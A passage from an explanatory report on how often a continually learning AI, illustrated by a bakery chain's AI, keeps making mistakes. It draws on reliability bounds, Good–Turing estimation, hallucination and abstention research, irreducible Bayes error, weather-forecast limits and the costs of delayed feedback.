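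After 1,000 decisions, a kind of situation with a probability of 1 in 100 adds almost nothing to the sum, because the AI has nearly always met it by then. A kind with a probability of one in a million adds only about one in a million, because it hardly ever comes up. A kind with a probability of 1 in 1,000 adds far more than either, about 4 in 10,000. After *T* decisions, the AI's mistakes come mostly from kinds whose probability is near 1/*T*.

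This gives a limit on the error rate. With a little calculus, *p*(1 − *p*)ᵀ is largest when *p* = 1/(*T* + 1), and its value there is just under 1/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718. No kind can add more than that, so with *N* kinds the error rate is always below

*N*/(*eT*).

Bishop and Bloomfield derived this bound for software in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*. In their version, *N* is the number of faults in a program, and running time replaces the number of decisions. Bishop proved the version for separate trials in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002). The bound is useful because it requires no record of past failures. An engineer who can estimate the number of faults at release can calculate an upper limit on the failure rate for any later date.

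If there are 10,000 kinds of decision, the AI's error rate after a million decisions is at most 0.37 per cent, and it can never make more than 10,000 mistakes in total. The rate comes close to 0.37 per cent if one routine kind makes up 99 per cent of decisions and each of the other 9,999 kinds has a probability of one in a million. If all 10,000 kinds are equally common, the chance of meeting a new one after a million decisions is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. We therefore can't tell much about the error rate from the number of kinds unless we also know how common each one is. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that the bound is too high by a factor of about four if the failure rates of a program's faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude.

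They also consider imperfect learning. If a fault has to cause several failures before anyone corrects it, the bound rises by the same factor. An AI that makes each kind of mistake 1.7 times on average, like the one whose learning loop worked 59 per cent of the time, would have a bound of about 0.62 per cent instead of 0.37. Faulty corrections hardly change the long-run bound as long as they are uncommon, because a new fault that replaces an old one soon has the same limit on its contribution. If each correction created 0.1 new faults on average, 10,000 faults would become about 11,100, but if each created one, the faults would never run out.

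The model overstates how many mistakes novelty causes. A first encounter that goes badly is a mistake only if the AI could have found the right answer by asking or testing, or could have declined to guess; otherwise it is bad luck.

### When the kinds never run out

The bound is useless if *N* is infinite. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds, each rarer than the last, with *p*ᵢ proportional to 1/*i*². The most common kind then makes up 61 per cent of decisions, the second 15 per cent, and the hundredth about 6 in 100,000.

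By the time the AI has made *T* decisions, it has met most of the kinds with a probability above 1/*T*. There are about √(0.61*T*) of these. The rarer kinds together have a probability of about 0.78/√*T*, and a more careful calculation, which allows for some common kinds still missing and some rare ones already met, gives

0.69/√*T*.

After a million decisions, the AI errs about once in 1,450 decisions. After a hundred million, it errs about once in 14,500, so a hundred times more experience makes errors only ten times rarer. A bakery chain making a million decisions a day would take about 1,300 years to reach an error rate of one in a million, and 1.3 billion years to reach one in a billion.

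After *T* decisions, the total number of mistakes is about 1.4√*T*, or 1.4 million for a trillion (10¹²) decisions. The total has no upper limit, because every kind of situation with a nonzero probability eventually comes up and causes one mistake.

The rate depends heavily on how quickly frequency drops from common kinds of situation to rare ones. Hutter works out how the error falls for several patterns, and the other two columns below follow from his results by arithmetic.

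| How common the kinds are | How the error rate falls | Experience needed to cut it tenfold | Mistakes after a trillion decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 kinds, all equally common | Exponentially | About 23,000 more decisions | 10,000 |
| Endless, each half as common as the one before | As 1/*T* | 10 times as much | About 40 |
| Endless, in proportion to 1/*i*² | As 1/√*T* | 100 times as much | About 1.4 million |
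| Endless, in proportion to 1/*i*^1.1 | As 1/*T*^(1/11) | 100 billion times as much | About 100 billion |

An AI can make far fewer mistakes when the list of possible kinds of mistake is endless than when it is finite. If each kind is half as common as the one before, the AI makes only 40 mistakes in a trillion decisions, although it never stops making them completely. If the kinds become rarer as slowly as in the bottom row, the AI still errs on about one decision in eleven after a trillion decisions. New kinds of mistake turn up more and more rarely in every row, as the optimist assumes, so that assumption alone does not show that mistakes become rare within any useful time.

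Which row is most like the real world? Many words in a language are rare. Hutter counted the first 20,469 words of a book and found that more than half of the different words appeared only once. He also cites measurements showing that the errors of large neural networks fall even more slowly than 1/√*T* as training data increases. A model with a fixed number of unknowns normally improves at least as fast as 1/√*T*, so he conjectures that real data have no limit to their complexity.

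This is suggestive, but it does not settle whether the kinds run out. Hutter calls his model "totally unrealistic" as a description of deep learning, though he believes it captures at least one true reason for the slow improvement. In his word count, the error at first falls roughly as it would with an endless vocabulary, and it drops faster only once the learner has met most of the words. So a bakery partway through a long list of kinds could not tell from its error rate whether the list had an end.

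### Estimating what has not yet turned up

A learner can estimate its missing mass without knowing how many kinds exist, by dividing the number of kinds it has met exactly once by the number of decisions it has made. The method goes back to Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If the bakery's AI has made a million decisions and has met 700 kinds exactly once, the chance that its next decision is of a new kind is about 700 in a million, or 0.07 per cent.

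The chance that kind *i* comes up exactly once in *T* decisions is *Tp*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵀ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by *T* gives the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵀ⁻¹, which is the expected missing mass after *T* − 1 decisions. Intuitively, if many kinds have come up only once, there are probably many similar kinds that haven't come up yet.

When cases come independently from a fixed source, the AI can use its record to estimate how often it will meet unfamiliar situations. It could tell its owners, "I expect about 700 unfamiliar situations in the next million decisions." The halving algorithm could not give the optimist such an estimate, because an opponent might be choosing the cases, and a clean record then meant little.

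The estimate measures how often new situations arise, though, not how serious they are, so a fire counts the same as a misspelt order. It also becomes unreliable when the missing mass is tiny. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, cites classical results that the estimate is accurate to within roughly 1/√*T* after *T* decisions, for any source of cases. After a million decisions, this allows an error of about a tenth of a percentage point, which is more than the estimate itself. The estimate is usually much closer than that, but an AI with no one-off kinds on record can't conclude that it has seen everything.

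### Facts that appear only once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use the same count to explain some of the false statements that chatbots make confidently. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

They focus on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to imitate a large body of text. Suppose the text contains only true statements, some of which give people's birthdays. A model that imitates it well will state birthdays about as often as the text does, including those of people whose birthdays it has not seen. It cannot work out an unseen birthday from anything else it knows, so it must guess among 365 dates, and nearly all of these guesses will be false. The share of birthday statements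 that are false is roughly the missing mass, which the model's developers can estimate by counting the birthdays that appear exactly once in the text.

If a fifth of the birthday statements in the training text are about birthdays that appear nowhere else in it, the model should therefore get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts a few small terms, which lowers this minimum to about 19 per cent for a billion training statements, less a correction for any mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the text. Kalai and colleagues also show that some learning method comes close to this minimum, so it is close to the best error rate possible for a model whose probabilities match the text.

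The bound applies to facts that follow no pattern. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training data. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can often spell a word correctly even if it has seldom seen it. The theory explains invented book titles less well, because models often make them up even though a real title usually appears in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a neural network may store titles less well than a database does.

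The bound also does not show that AI systems must keep making false statements. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. The theorem would not apply to it because it would no longer imitate the text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, since some questions have no answer that anyone can find, but that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can abstain.

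Kalai and colleagues argue that models abstain too little because of the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. They propose telling the model that it will lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability *c*, answering then earns it an average of *c* − (1 − *c*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is more than zero only if *c* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 90 per cent, the model loses nine points for a wrong answer and should answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure.

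A 2026 study tested a simple way of making four models from 2025 abstain more. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 per cent of the questions, but its right answers also fell, from 71 to 61 per cent. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44 to 14 per cent, and its right answers from 49 to 42. The models could therefore avoid most of their false statements, but doing so would have lowered their scores on an ordinary test. When the researchers deducted three or nine points for each wrong answer, and told the models so, all four scored below zero without the extra check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

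A persistent learner could use abstention in the same way. It can ask someone, run a test, or take a cautious option instead of guessing, but it first has to recognise that the situation is new. This is easy with Hutter's table, because a case is either in the table or not. An AI that generalises will find some resemblance between a new case and old ones, as Sandberg worried, and may confidently apply the wrong lesson. Abstaining is also harder for an AI that runs a bakery than for one that answers questions, because it has little time to wait and baking nothing is also a decision.

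### When new kinds keep arriving

So far the set of possible situations has stayed the same, even where it was endless. Now suppose new kinds keep appearing, at an average rate of *v* per decision, and the AI mishandles a fraction *g* of them the first time. Mistakes on the original kinds become rarer as before, but the error rate no longer tends to zero. It settles near

*gv*.

For example, suppose a chain makes a million decisions a day, 1,000 new kinds of situation arise each year, and the AI mishandles one in ten of them. It will eventually make about 100 mistakes a year, or one in 3.65 million decisions, for as long as new kinds keep arising at that rate. This is true however rare each kind is, provided that it eventually comes up. If each comes up about once a year, a backlog of about 100 future mistakes builds up. If each comes up once in ten years, the backlog takes longer to build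 up and grows to about 1,000. In both cases, the AI ends up making 100 mistakes a year, because mistakes leave the backlog as fast as new ones enter it. The rate is lower only if some kinds disappear before the AI meets them.

The bakery chain whose new products brought 20 new kinds of mistake a year is an example, with *g* equal to 1. If a chain doubles the number of decisions it makes without adding new products, its error rate halves, but it makes as many mistakes a year as before.

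Not every change raises *v*. The first summer brings a run of new mistakes, but the tenth brings few, because the AI has already met hot mornings. Bishop and Bloomfield find the same in programs with several different uses. The failure rate jumps whenever people switch to a new use, but once every use has had its share of running time, the old bound holds again. A lasting shift is more serious. Bishop describes a small program with two equal branches. If tests send 99 per cent of the cases down one branch and users then send half down each, the bound on failures rises about 17-fold. If the tests divide the cases equally, the bound stays the same whichever branch users later prefer. An AI that rehearses in simulation should therefore practise hot mornings about as often as cool ones, even if its own town is usually cold.

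Researchers who study continual learning, in which an AI system keeps learning after people start using it, often build tests that never run out of new kinds of input. One well-known test uses pictures of handwritten digits and keeps shuffling their pixels in new ways. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, point out that even a learner with unlimited memory would keep meeting new information in this test. They consider such sudden shuffles unnatural because most real changes are gradual. They prefer a test world that follows fixed rules but is too large for any learner with limited memory to store.

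The learner itself creates some of the new situations. An AI that invents a sourdough made with seaweed has to learn how seaweed affects the rise, and one that redesigns the ovens has to learn how the new ovens fail. A successful learner may raise its own *v*, because it has more resources for new products and can take on work it used to leave alone.

Opponents are another source of new situations, and a more dangerous one than chance. Suppose the AI pays forged invoices that arrive in a particular format on a public holiday. By accident, this might happen once in a billion decisions. A fraudster who discovers the weakness can exploit it on the next holiday, and if all 10,000 shops run copies of the same AI, the fraudster can send 10,000 invoices before the first correction. Estimates of the missing mass don't account for this risk, because they assume that the next case comes from the same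 source as the earlier ones.

Still, an AI that corrects itself quickly makes each trick less profitable. If finding a new trick costs more than it earns before the AI learns to catch it, fraudsters have little reason to look for one. So *v* depends partly on how quickly the AI learns, and a fast learner may face fewer attacks.

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general reason to expect that *v* will never reach zero. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are solvable but inevitable, because every solution creates new ones that nobody can foresee before gaining the knowledge that reveals them. The essay *AGI isn't close* relies on a similar idea.

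If Deutsch is right, no learner will ever run out of new situations. But a learner can face a new problem without making a mistake. A bakery that has never made gluten-free bread has a problem when a customer asks for it, but it makes a mistake only if it handles the problem worse than it could have. Deutsch's argument also doesn't establish how often new problems arrive compared with the number of decisions. The chain with 20 new kinds of mistake a year still had a very low error rate. His view therefore counts more against a finite total of mistakes than against a low error rate.

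### How low could it go?

An AI can reduce *g* by learning general theories instead of separate cases. If it knows that yeast works faster in warm dough, it can handle its first hot morning, a new oven room and a shop in a hotter country without making a mistake in any of them. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) compares Hutter's table with learners that can work out rules. The data come from an invented grammar in which each symbol expands into a group of smaller symbols, which expand in turn. If there are ten symbols, each can expand into a pair in ten ways, and this happens three times over, the grammar can produce 100 million different inputs. A table would have to store every one of them. A learner that finds the rules makes far fewer errors after on the order of 10,000 examples, and can then handle nearly all of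 the other 99.99 per cent of inputs without having seen them.

This is the optimist's best reply, because it means mistakes can become rare even if *v* stays high. In the bakery chain with 1,000 new kinds of situation a year, cutting *g* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would reduce mistakes from 100 to 10.

However, theories help only where there is something to explain. The invented grammar has rules to find, but the AI can't work out from any theory when a new customer was born or that she is allergic to sesame, so it has to ask her. A theory can also fail outside the range in which people have tested it. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory of gravity to work out that an unseen planet was disturbing Uranus, and observers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but that planet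 does not exist. Newton's theory is slightly wrong so close to the Sun, and Le Verrier could not have learned this from the theory itself.

The other possibility is to lower *v*. A technologically mature society, which has already developed nearly every technology it could, would no longer face the side effects of new inventions. *AGI and Lock-in* lists technological maturity as one of the conditions that might stabilize the world's values without much deliberate effort. Technological maturity would probably also reduce new kinds of mistake, though not to zero. Chess players still reach positions that nobody has seen before, even though the rules have hardly changed for centuries.

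A society could also stop the changes on purpose, without waiting for maturity. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a cautious institution that keeps its AI systems away from any input they might misjudge. When it cannot examine a dilemma properly, it chooses a safe but suboptimal resolution. A bakery could similarly refuse all orders for cakes it has not made before.

The bakery would lose those customers. If it could have learned to make the new cakes at a reasonable cost, it would also be repeating the same mistake every time it turned an order away. A whole society could lose much more. Deutsch argues that societies that stop creating knowledge eventually meet a problem they don't know how to solve. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that an institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the expanding Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in a few billion years.

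## Which errors remain however much it learns?

Suppose a café buys 40 rolls from a bakery on some mornings and none on others, and an AI has to decide whether to bake them before it knows which it will be. The AI has recorded the weekday, the weather and everything else it can observe. On mornings when all these facts are the same, the café buys rolls 70 per cent of the time. The AI's best prediction for those mornings is that the café will order, and that prediction will be wrong 30 per cent of the time however many more mornings the AI learns from.

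Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. If *P*(*y*|*x*) is the true probability of outcome *y* given the observable facts *x*, the Bayes error is the average over all cases of

1 − (the largest *P*(*y*|*x*)).

The AI may have seen thousands of such mornings, so this situation isn't new to it. More data would still help, because it has to estimate the 70 per cent from its records. The estimate is typically off by about 4.6 percentage points after 100 mornings and about 0.5 after 10,000. That uncertainty is reducible, but the 30 per cent error rate from always predicting an order is irreducible. Predicting an order on a random 70 per cent of mornings, to match the pattern, would raise the error rate to 42 per cent.

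### Missing facts and pure chance

The Bayes error depends on what the AI can observe. Suppose a theatre next to the café puts on a matinee every other day. The café orders rolls on 95 per cent of matinee days and 45 per cent of other days, or 70 per cent of days overall. An AI that reads the theatre's programme can predict an order on matinee days and none on the others, and be wrong 25 per cent of the time instead of 30. The extra five points of error seemed irreducible only because the AI didn't have the programme.

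As far as physicists know, some uncertainty would remain whatever we measured. Many smoke alarms contain americium-241, a radioactive metal. Each atom has an even chance of decaying within about 430 years, but no measurement can show which atom will decay next. In some interpretations of quantum mechanics, hidden facts determine when each atom decays, but nobody could use those facts to predict it.

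The alarm works anyway, because about 37,000 atoms decay in it every second, and that number typically varies by only about half a per cent. Customers average out in the same way. If 10,000 people each have a 2 per cent chance of buying a loaf today, independently of one another, the shop will sell about 200 loaves, give or take 14. A chain of 10,000 such shops will sell about two million, give or take 1,400, which is less than a tenth of a per cent. The AI can therefore predict very accurately how much flour the chain needs, even if it predicts individual customers badly. Averaging fails when something affects all the customers at once, as a heatwave would.

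### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The bakery would like to know about heatwaves well in advance, but the weather is chaotic, which means that tiny differences in its present state grow into large differences later. Chaos doesn't require chance, so a forecaster who knew the exact state of the air and could calculate perfectly might predict a chaotic atmosphere as far ahead as they liked. But nobody can measure the air exactly.

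*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the idea that forecasts fail after about two weeks to a 1966 estimate that errors double every five days. Steady doubling would not set a fixed limit, because each halving of the error in the starting measurements would gain another five days. Forecasting a month further ahead would take measurements 64 times as accurate. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that smaller errors grow faster, which could set a limit that better measurements cannot remove. Such a limit is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. For example, if the first halving gains five days and each later one gains half as much as the one before, all the halvings together gain less than ten days.

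Later estimates are slightly longer than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim cite a finding that measurements ten times as accurate as today's would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. They also cite simulations of pairs of nearly identical atmospheres, in which the differences stopped growing after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

Within these limits, AI weather models that learn from about 40 years of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using a tiny fraction of the computation. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an old estimate that forecasting from past data would take 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed a forecaster who searches for a past day resembling today, much like the learner with a table in Hutter's model. Neural networks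 instead learn rules that apply to many different days. The gap between 10³⁰ years and 40 is a reason to be cautious about calling an error irreducible.

The AI models have not clearly moved the limit. Forecasters commonly call a forecast skilful while its departures from the seasonal average correlate with the real ones at 0.6 or higher. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained a model that was skilful for 9.1 days by that standard. For weeks two to six, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has built an AI model that roughly matches its physics-based one. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) report in *AIFS-SUBS* that the AI model uses about 200 times less energy per forecast, though it runs at a coarser resolution.

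Matching the older model at that range is a modest achievement. In an ECMWF competition in autumn 2025, six national and international weather centres' rain forecasts for three and four weeks ahead were less accurate than historical averages. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which combined physics with machine learning. It scored 0.06 to 0.07 for rain, on a scale where 0 is as good as the historical average and 1 is perfect. The system corrected systematic errors in existing forecasts, so some of the error at this range was reducible.

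Some errors may also remain because the AI lacks relevant information. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) compares AI models with an Australian physics-based system over 38 years of past weather. The AI models were slightly better in the first week, but the average of the physics-based system's forecasts was better in weeks three and four. The AI models had no data on the ocean below its surface, which changes slowly and affects later weather. But the AI models did about as well as a single physics-based forecast, so much of the gap may come from averaging.

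#### Has AI broken the two-week limit?

Vonich and Hakim argue that the atmosphere may be predictable for much longer. They adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, until its forecasts matched what had happened. Its forecasts of large-scale air pressure patterns then stayed skilful for 27.5 days. They suggest that small errors may affect large weather systems less than Lorenz thought.

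This method needs the future weather to choose the starting conditions, so nobody can forecast with it. It might also exploit quirks of GraphCast instead of finding the true state of the air. When Vonich and Hakim fed the adjusted conditions to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its four-day error fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. But when they fitted only the first 14 days, the forecasts remained better than ordinary ones until nearly day 30. If the method had merely memorised the outcome, the advantage should have vanished soon after day 14.

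Another reason for doubt is that AI weather models tend to lack the butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues made tiny changes to the starting conditions, the resulting differences grew at the same rate however small the changes were. They attribute this to the training data, which leave out small, fast movements of the air. The version of Pangu-Weather that forecasts in 24-hour steps was skilful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The version that uses one-hour steps showed something like it, but was skilful for only 2 days. The hourly version may have lost skill sooner partly because it takes 24 times as many steps and can add an error at each one.

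Newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts may have the same gap. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them from one starting date in June 2021. One began with small-scale differences between its forecasts that were far too weak and did not grow as they should. The other three began with differences already near their maximum, so their results revealed little about early growth. If AI models leave out the errors that grow fastest, we cannot tell from the models' behaviour alone how much those errors limit forecasts.

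Even a one-month limit on forecasts would do little to help the bakery predict a shower on Saturday. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (Kieu, 2024) puts the limit for local rain at one or two days, and for the strength of a tropical cyclone at one to three days after its peak. The two-week limit applies to large patterns of air pressure. The AI can still predict, years ahead, that July will probably be warmer than January, and estimate how often a July morning will reach 31 degrees.

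### Opponents who toss coins

In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. Against an opponent who tosses a fair coin, no strategy wins more than half the time on average, however much the player learns. Learning does help against most people, who are somewhat predictable even when they try to be random. In the 1950s, Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger built machines at Bell Labs that usually beat human players by finding patterns in their choices.

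The bakery's AI likewise can't reliably predict an inspection if the inspector picks one of 250 working days at random. Its chance of naming the day in advance is 1 in 250, but it doesn't need to know the day if it keeps the kitchen clean every day.

The AI can also use randomness. Suppose a fraudster sends forged invoices for £500 each, the AI checks one invoice in ten at random, and a fraudster who is caught loses £5,000. Each forgery has a 90% chance of gaining £500 and a 10% chance of losing £5,000, so the fraudster loses £50 per attempt on average, even though the AI never predicts which invoices are forged.

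### Questions that cost too much to answer

Sometimes the AI has every relevant fact and still can't work out the answer. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will stop, which is also why Solomonoff's method can't be computed. So if suppliers send the bakery new ordering software, the AI cannot have a test that correctly predicts, for every possible program, whether it will freeze.

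The AI can still prove that many individual programs stop, reject the ones it can't assess, and restart anything that runs for more than a minute. It will therefore reject some good software.

Other questions have answers that take too long to find. A van can visit 20 shops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and checking a billion of them a second would take 77 years. Better algorithms find the shortest route for 20 shops in about a second, but no known method is fast for every large set of stops, and most experts believe that none exists. If finding the shortest route would take a day of computing and save the van only five minutes, it makes sense to accept a slightly longer one.

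A simple rule can also produce a future that takes a lot of computation to predict. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. The rule fits in a table with eight entries, yet with the right starting row it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar and colleagues suggest it as a test world for learners. They let a neural network see part of the row and asked it to predict what came next. Deeper networks made smaller errors, and each time the depth increased by the same factor, the error fell by roughly the same proportion. Nothing in this world is random, but some of the errors came from cells the network could not see and some from its limited size.

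### A learner smaller than its world

Disk space is cheap enough for a persistent learner to keep all its records, but reading them all before every decision is impractical. A chain that makes a million decisions a day and stores a kilobyte about each would add only 365 gigabytes a year. A machine that reads ten gigabytes a second would need about 36 seconds to go through one year's records. To read them all before every decision, the chain would need about 420 such machines after its first year and 42,000 after a century. In practice the AI has to work from a summary or search for records that seem relevant, and either can miss something relevant.

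Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, separate the resulting errors into two parts. They compare three predictions, each of which gives a probability for every possible outcome:

- *P*\*, the best prediction from the learner's full history;
- *P̃*, the best prediction from its state, meaning the information it has kept and can use;
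- *P*, the prediction it actually makes.

To compare two predictions, let *D*(*Q*‖*P*) be the sum over all outcomes *y* of *Q*(*y*) ln(*Q*(*y*)/*P*(*y*)). This measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they move apart. Then, on average,

*D*(*P*\*‖*P*) = *D*(*P*\*‖*P̃*) + *D*(*P̃*‖*P*),

or, in words, prediction error = informational error + inferential error. The informational error comes from what the learner's state has lost, and the inferential error comes from poor use of what it kept. To prove this, we write the gap between ln *P*\* and ln *P* as the gap from *P*\* to *P̃* plus the gap from *P̃* to *P*, and take the average of each.

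Suppose the bakery's AI once read the theatre's programme but no longer has it. With the programme, the right probability of an order would be 95 per cent on matinee days and 45 per cent on others. The best prediction it can make from its remaining information is 70 per cent every day. Suppose it reasons badly and predicts 60 per cent instead. Each prediction's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. The AI's average score of 0.63 has three parts.

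| Part of the score | Size | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible, given the full history | 0.44 | New kinds of observation, if any exist |
| Informational | 0.17 | Keeping or recovering the programme |
| Inferential | 0.02 | Better reasoning from what the AI still has |

More computing power applied to the same summary could remove only the 0.02. Estimating 60 per cent instead of 70 doesn't change the AI's yes-or-no prediction, since it predicts an order either way, but losing the programme raises its share of wrong predictions from 25 to 30 per cent.

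Kumar, Marklund and colleagues prove that the useful information in a learner's state cannot exceed the total information it holds. This limit is weak for one prediction, since a single bit can record whether today has a matinee, but the AI has to decide what to keep before it knows which questions will come up. As an example of a common design, they describe a system that predicts electricity prices by training a new network from scratch each month on the past twelve months of data. It loses anything it could have learned only from older data. Forgetting information does no harm if it will never matter again, so the aim is to keep only what will be useful.

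Kumar and colleagues go further and say that a learner with limited capacity will always have a nonzero average error. Capacity here means how much information about the past the learner's state can hold. Error means how far its predictions are from the best ones based on the full history, averaged over an endless run. The claim also requires that good predictions keep depending on more of the past than the learner can hold. Without that condition, even a small learner can have zero error. For example, it can perfectly predict a world that alternates between day and night, and it can give the exact probabilities for a fair coin.

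One proposal is to make test worlds hard enough that the best possible learner's error falls in proportion to 1/*c*ᵏ, where *c* is its capacity and *k* is a positive number. Cutting the error tenfold would then take ten times the capacity if *k* is 1, and a hundred times if *k* is one half. This is a test design inspired by how language models improve with size, and it doesn't prove that the real world behaves this way. If it does, a persistent learner could keep lowering its error by adding hardware, but the error would approach zero only if capacity grew without limit, so experience alone would not be enough.

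### Are these mistakes at all?

If a mistake is any prediction that turns out wrong, the café example is a counterexample to the argument for near-zero mistakes. Even after a million years, an AI that has the programme and predicts as well as anyone could will still be wrong on a quarter of mornings.

But by this report's definition, a sound decision that turns out badly is not a mistake. Suppose the 40 rolls cost £8 to bake and the café pays £40 for them. Baking every morning then earns an average of £20 a day. Even on days without a matinee, when an order is less likely than not, baking earns an average of £10. The AI should therefore bake every day, and although it will throw away 30 per cent of the batches, baking them was not a mistake. Reading the theatre's programme would improve its predictions but wouldn't change its decisions.

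On this definition, the number of mistakes could fall to zero while bad outcomes continued. Lost information is a borderline case. If the AI deleted the programme when it could easily have kept it, the mistake was the deletion, not the later prediction. If it had room for only one document, keeping the list of allergens instead was a good choice.

This definition could let an AI, or the company that owns it, call every failure bad luck. The AI's records provide a partial check. If it gives a 70 per cent chance of an order on 1,000 mornings, about 700 orders should follow, typically give or take 14. If only 620 do, the AI's probabilities are wrong. But an AI that has no information about the theatre would still pass this test, since 70 per cent is the right average. Nobody can show from the AI's forecasts alone that its remaining errors are irreducible, so someone has to try new sources of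 information or compare the AI with a forecaster who has them.

### Reducing the harm without predicting better

Bad luck can leave customers without bread even when the AI makes no mistake, so it makes sense to reduce that harm too. The simplest way is to keep spare stock. A shop that sells 200 loaves a day, give or take 14, will run out on about half of all days if it bakes exactly 200, but on only about one day in 44 if it bakes 228. Across a chain of 10,000 shops, those 28 spare loaves per shop add up to 280,000 a day. If the shops could share bread instantly, a common reserve of 2,800 would give the chain as a whole the same protection, because low demand at some shops would usually offset high demand at others. Real shops cannot move bread that fast, but they can share flour or spare ovens.

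Insurance shares losses in a similar way. A fire that would cost £500,000 and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year costs £500 a year on average. The owner may be willing to pay £800 a year to avoid the risk of ruin. Insurance doesn't make the fire less likely. The insurer can offer this price only if its customers' buildings don't all burn down at once.

Being able to undo a decision reduces the harm from a wrong guess. If the bakery can freeze unsold rolls and recover £6 of the £8 it spent on them, it loses an average of 60p a morning to the café's unpredictability instead of £2.40. Waiting can also help, because a bakery that decides on Friday whether to run a market stall on Saturday can use a rain forecast that didn't exist ten days earlier.

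Better sensors reduce the uncertainty itself. A probe in the dough measures a temperature that the AI would otherwise have to guess from the weather. Sometimes the bakery can just ask for the information. If the café agreed to order the evening before in return for £2 off each order, the AI would no longer have to predict the order. The discount would cost the bakery £1.40 a morning on average and save it the £2.40 it loses on unsold rolls. But if the bakery already freezes its unsold rolls, the uncertainty costs it only 60p a morning, so the AI should keep predicting the order.

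## What if a mistake goes unnoticed or cannot be undone?

The bakery's AI could learn how often the café orders because it saw each morning whether an order came. With many other decisions, an AI would never find out whether it was right, or would find out only decades later or through a disaster that ends its learning.

### Answers that come late or never

Asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer. Suppose a bakery chain started using a preservative that caused a disease after a similar delay of 30 years. If its 10,000 shops each sold 200 loaves a day, the chain would sell about 22 billion loaves before the first customers fell ill.

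Delayed feedback can multiply mistakes even for an ideal learner. With 1,000 candidate rules, the halving algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes if it sees each outcome immediately. Now suppose the AI judges one new ingredient a month and each outcome takes 30 years, or 360 decisions, to arrive. It could run 361 copies of the algorithm in rotation, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last decision before making the next. Each copy makes at most 9 mistakes, so the limit rises to 3,249. The limit is still finite, and an AI that keeps running can wait for the results.

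Tracing the cause is harder. Over 30 years, the chain and its customers will both have changed thousands of things. If the preservative raises the risk of a common disease from 10 to 11 per cent, the AI would need to compare roughly 15,000 people who ate it with 15,000 who did not. If all 10,000 shops adopted it at the same time, there may be nobody left to compare. The AI can avoid this by first trying each change in a random half of the shops, but this delays the good changes in the other half.

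Sometimes an AI's own decision prevents it from discovering a mistake. A lender that turns down an applicant never finds out whether that person would have repaid. Suppose an AI lets cafés buy bread on credit, earning £50 from each café that pays and losing £450 on each that doesn't. It should accept new cafés as long as fewer than one in ten fail to pay. If the true figure is one in twenty, there is still about a 9 per cent chance that two or more of the first ten will fail to pay. If the AI then refuses all new cafés, it will never find out that it was wrong. With 1,000 applicants a year, it gives up about £25,000 a year in profit for as long as it runs.

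The AI soon corrects the opposite error, trusting bad payers, because their bills go unpaid. Over time, its remaining mistakes are therefore mostly cases of too much caution. To find them, the AI has to accept some applicants it expects to lose money on. If it accepts 100 new cafés as a test and a fifth of them fail to pay, the test costs about £5,000. That is much less than £25,000 a year, so never running the test would also be a mistake. But the AI can't test an option it has been refusing if trying it could do irreversible harm, such as burning down the shop.

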